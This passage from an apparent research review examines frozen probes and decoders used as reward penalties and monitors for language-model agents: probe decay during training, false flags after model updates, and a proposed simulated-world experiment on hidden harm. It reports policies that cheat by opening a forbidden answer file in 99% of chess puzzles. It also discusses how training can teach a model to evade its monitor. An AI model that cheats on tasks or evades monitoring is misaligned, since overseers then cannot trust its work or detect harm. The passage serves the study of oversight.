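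*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found faster decay in models still in training. In all six pairs tested, probes matched to such a model fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further steps. Rotating the activations back recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the representation had changed shape as well as rotated.

AUROC can miss some of the damage when a model is updated but its probe is not. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to later versions of the same models. The probes' AUROC, which measures how well they rank prompts, stayed high enough for Tsatsos to judge them reusable. But on versions trained to imitate another model, the probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

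A reward could have the same problem. If every answer's score rises by 0.2, a method that compares each answer with the group average is unaffected, because the average also rises by 0.2. But if only the scores of alarming but harmless answers rise, training will discourage those answers.

### What carried over without an update

Some fixed decoders have had effects well beyond the examples used to build them. Fel and colleagues tested the policies trained on Countdown, without further training, on 512 chess puzzles. A file contained the best move, and the prompt included an instruction not to open it.

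| Policy | Opened the file | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| After ordinary training on Countdown | 99% | 1% |
| After training with a decoded penalty | at most 0.4% | 48 to 71% |

No decoder affected the policies during the chess test, so the table shows how far the trained behaviour carried over. The policies had learned more than to avoid one particular file. But both tasks put the answer in a file the prompt explicitly forbade, so the policies may have learned only to avoid forbidden files.

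Fel and colleagues' decoder gives some evidence that a fixed decoder can handle new cases. They calculated its difference of means from artificial examples of honest and cheating solutions to general programming tasks, and it still worked as a penalty on Countdown, a number puzzle. The concept extended only modestly, since in both kinds of cheating a model uses tools and breaks the rules of its task.

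The hallucination reward probes fitted to the original Gemma also worked about as well on the trained policy's activations, so developers wouldn't have to keep the original model in memory after training. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model changed its behaviour far more easily than its representations, but they call the result "only a first data point".

Choosing the best of 32 repairs mainly tests whether the probes rank the repairs correctly, but the monitoring probes provide some evidence about the size of the scores. With a threshold that Prasad and colleagues had not adjusted for the trained policy, 85 to 88 per cent of flagged claims were unsupported. This was also an easy case, because the frozen reader ruled out a direct gradient.

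### From short training runs to lifelong learning

These language models already represented cheating, harm and false claims when researchers fitted the decoders, and most of the reward training lasted only 50 to 400 updates. An agent that learns from scratch starts with no concept of deception to decode. Once it forms one, the concept may keep changing as long as the agent learns.

Short runs can also hide a probe's slow decline. If its AUROC starts at 0.98 and falls by 0.01 every 150 updates, the probe looks stable in a run as long as Countdown's but reaches chance after 7,200 updates. Fel and colleagues warn that different forms of evasion develop at different speeds, so a method that is harmless in a short run may defeat its monitor in a longer one.

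The problem might also be less severe for Byrnes's agent than for language models, because the agent learns its concepts only from prediction. Those concepts would still change as the agent learned about the world, but reward would not directly push them away from the decoder.

A better test would train an agent from random weights in a simulated world with other characters, where the experimenters always know who is being harmed. The agent would learn its model of the world only from prediction. A simple built-in detector would label harm when the victim was in view, and a decoder trained on those labels would feed the reward. The experimenters could compare four decoders:

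- one that stops learning early;
- one that always learns, and counts harm out of view as no harm;
- one that learns only when the victim is in view;
- one refitted at regular intervals to the same labelled scenes.

Partway through, unfamiliar-looking characters would appear, and the agent would get a way to gain by harming others out of sight. The experimenters would measure how well each decoder detected the hidden harm and how often the agent chose it. They would also need many random seeds to measure path-dependence, and runs long enough for the agent's concepts to change several times. In a second version, reward would also train the world model, which would show how much the results depend on keeping reward out of the world model's training.

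If Byrnes is right, the decoder that always learns should stop responding to hidden harm, while the one that learns only when the victim is in view should keep responding. The unfamiliar characters would be a harder test for the second decoder, because it would never learn about them if the built-in detector didn't recognise them.
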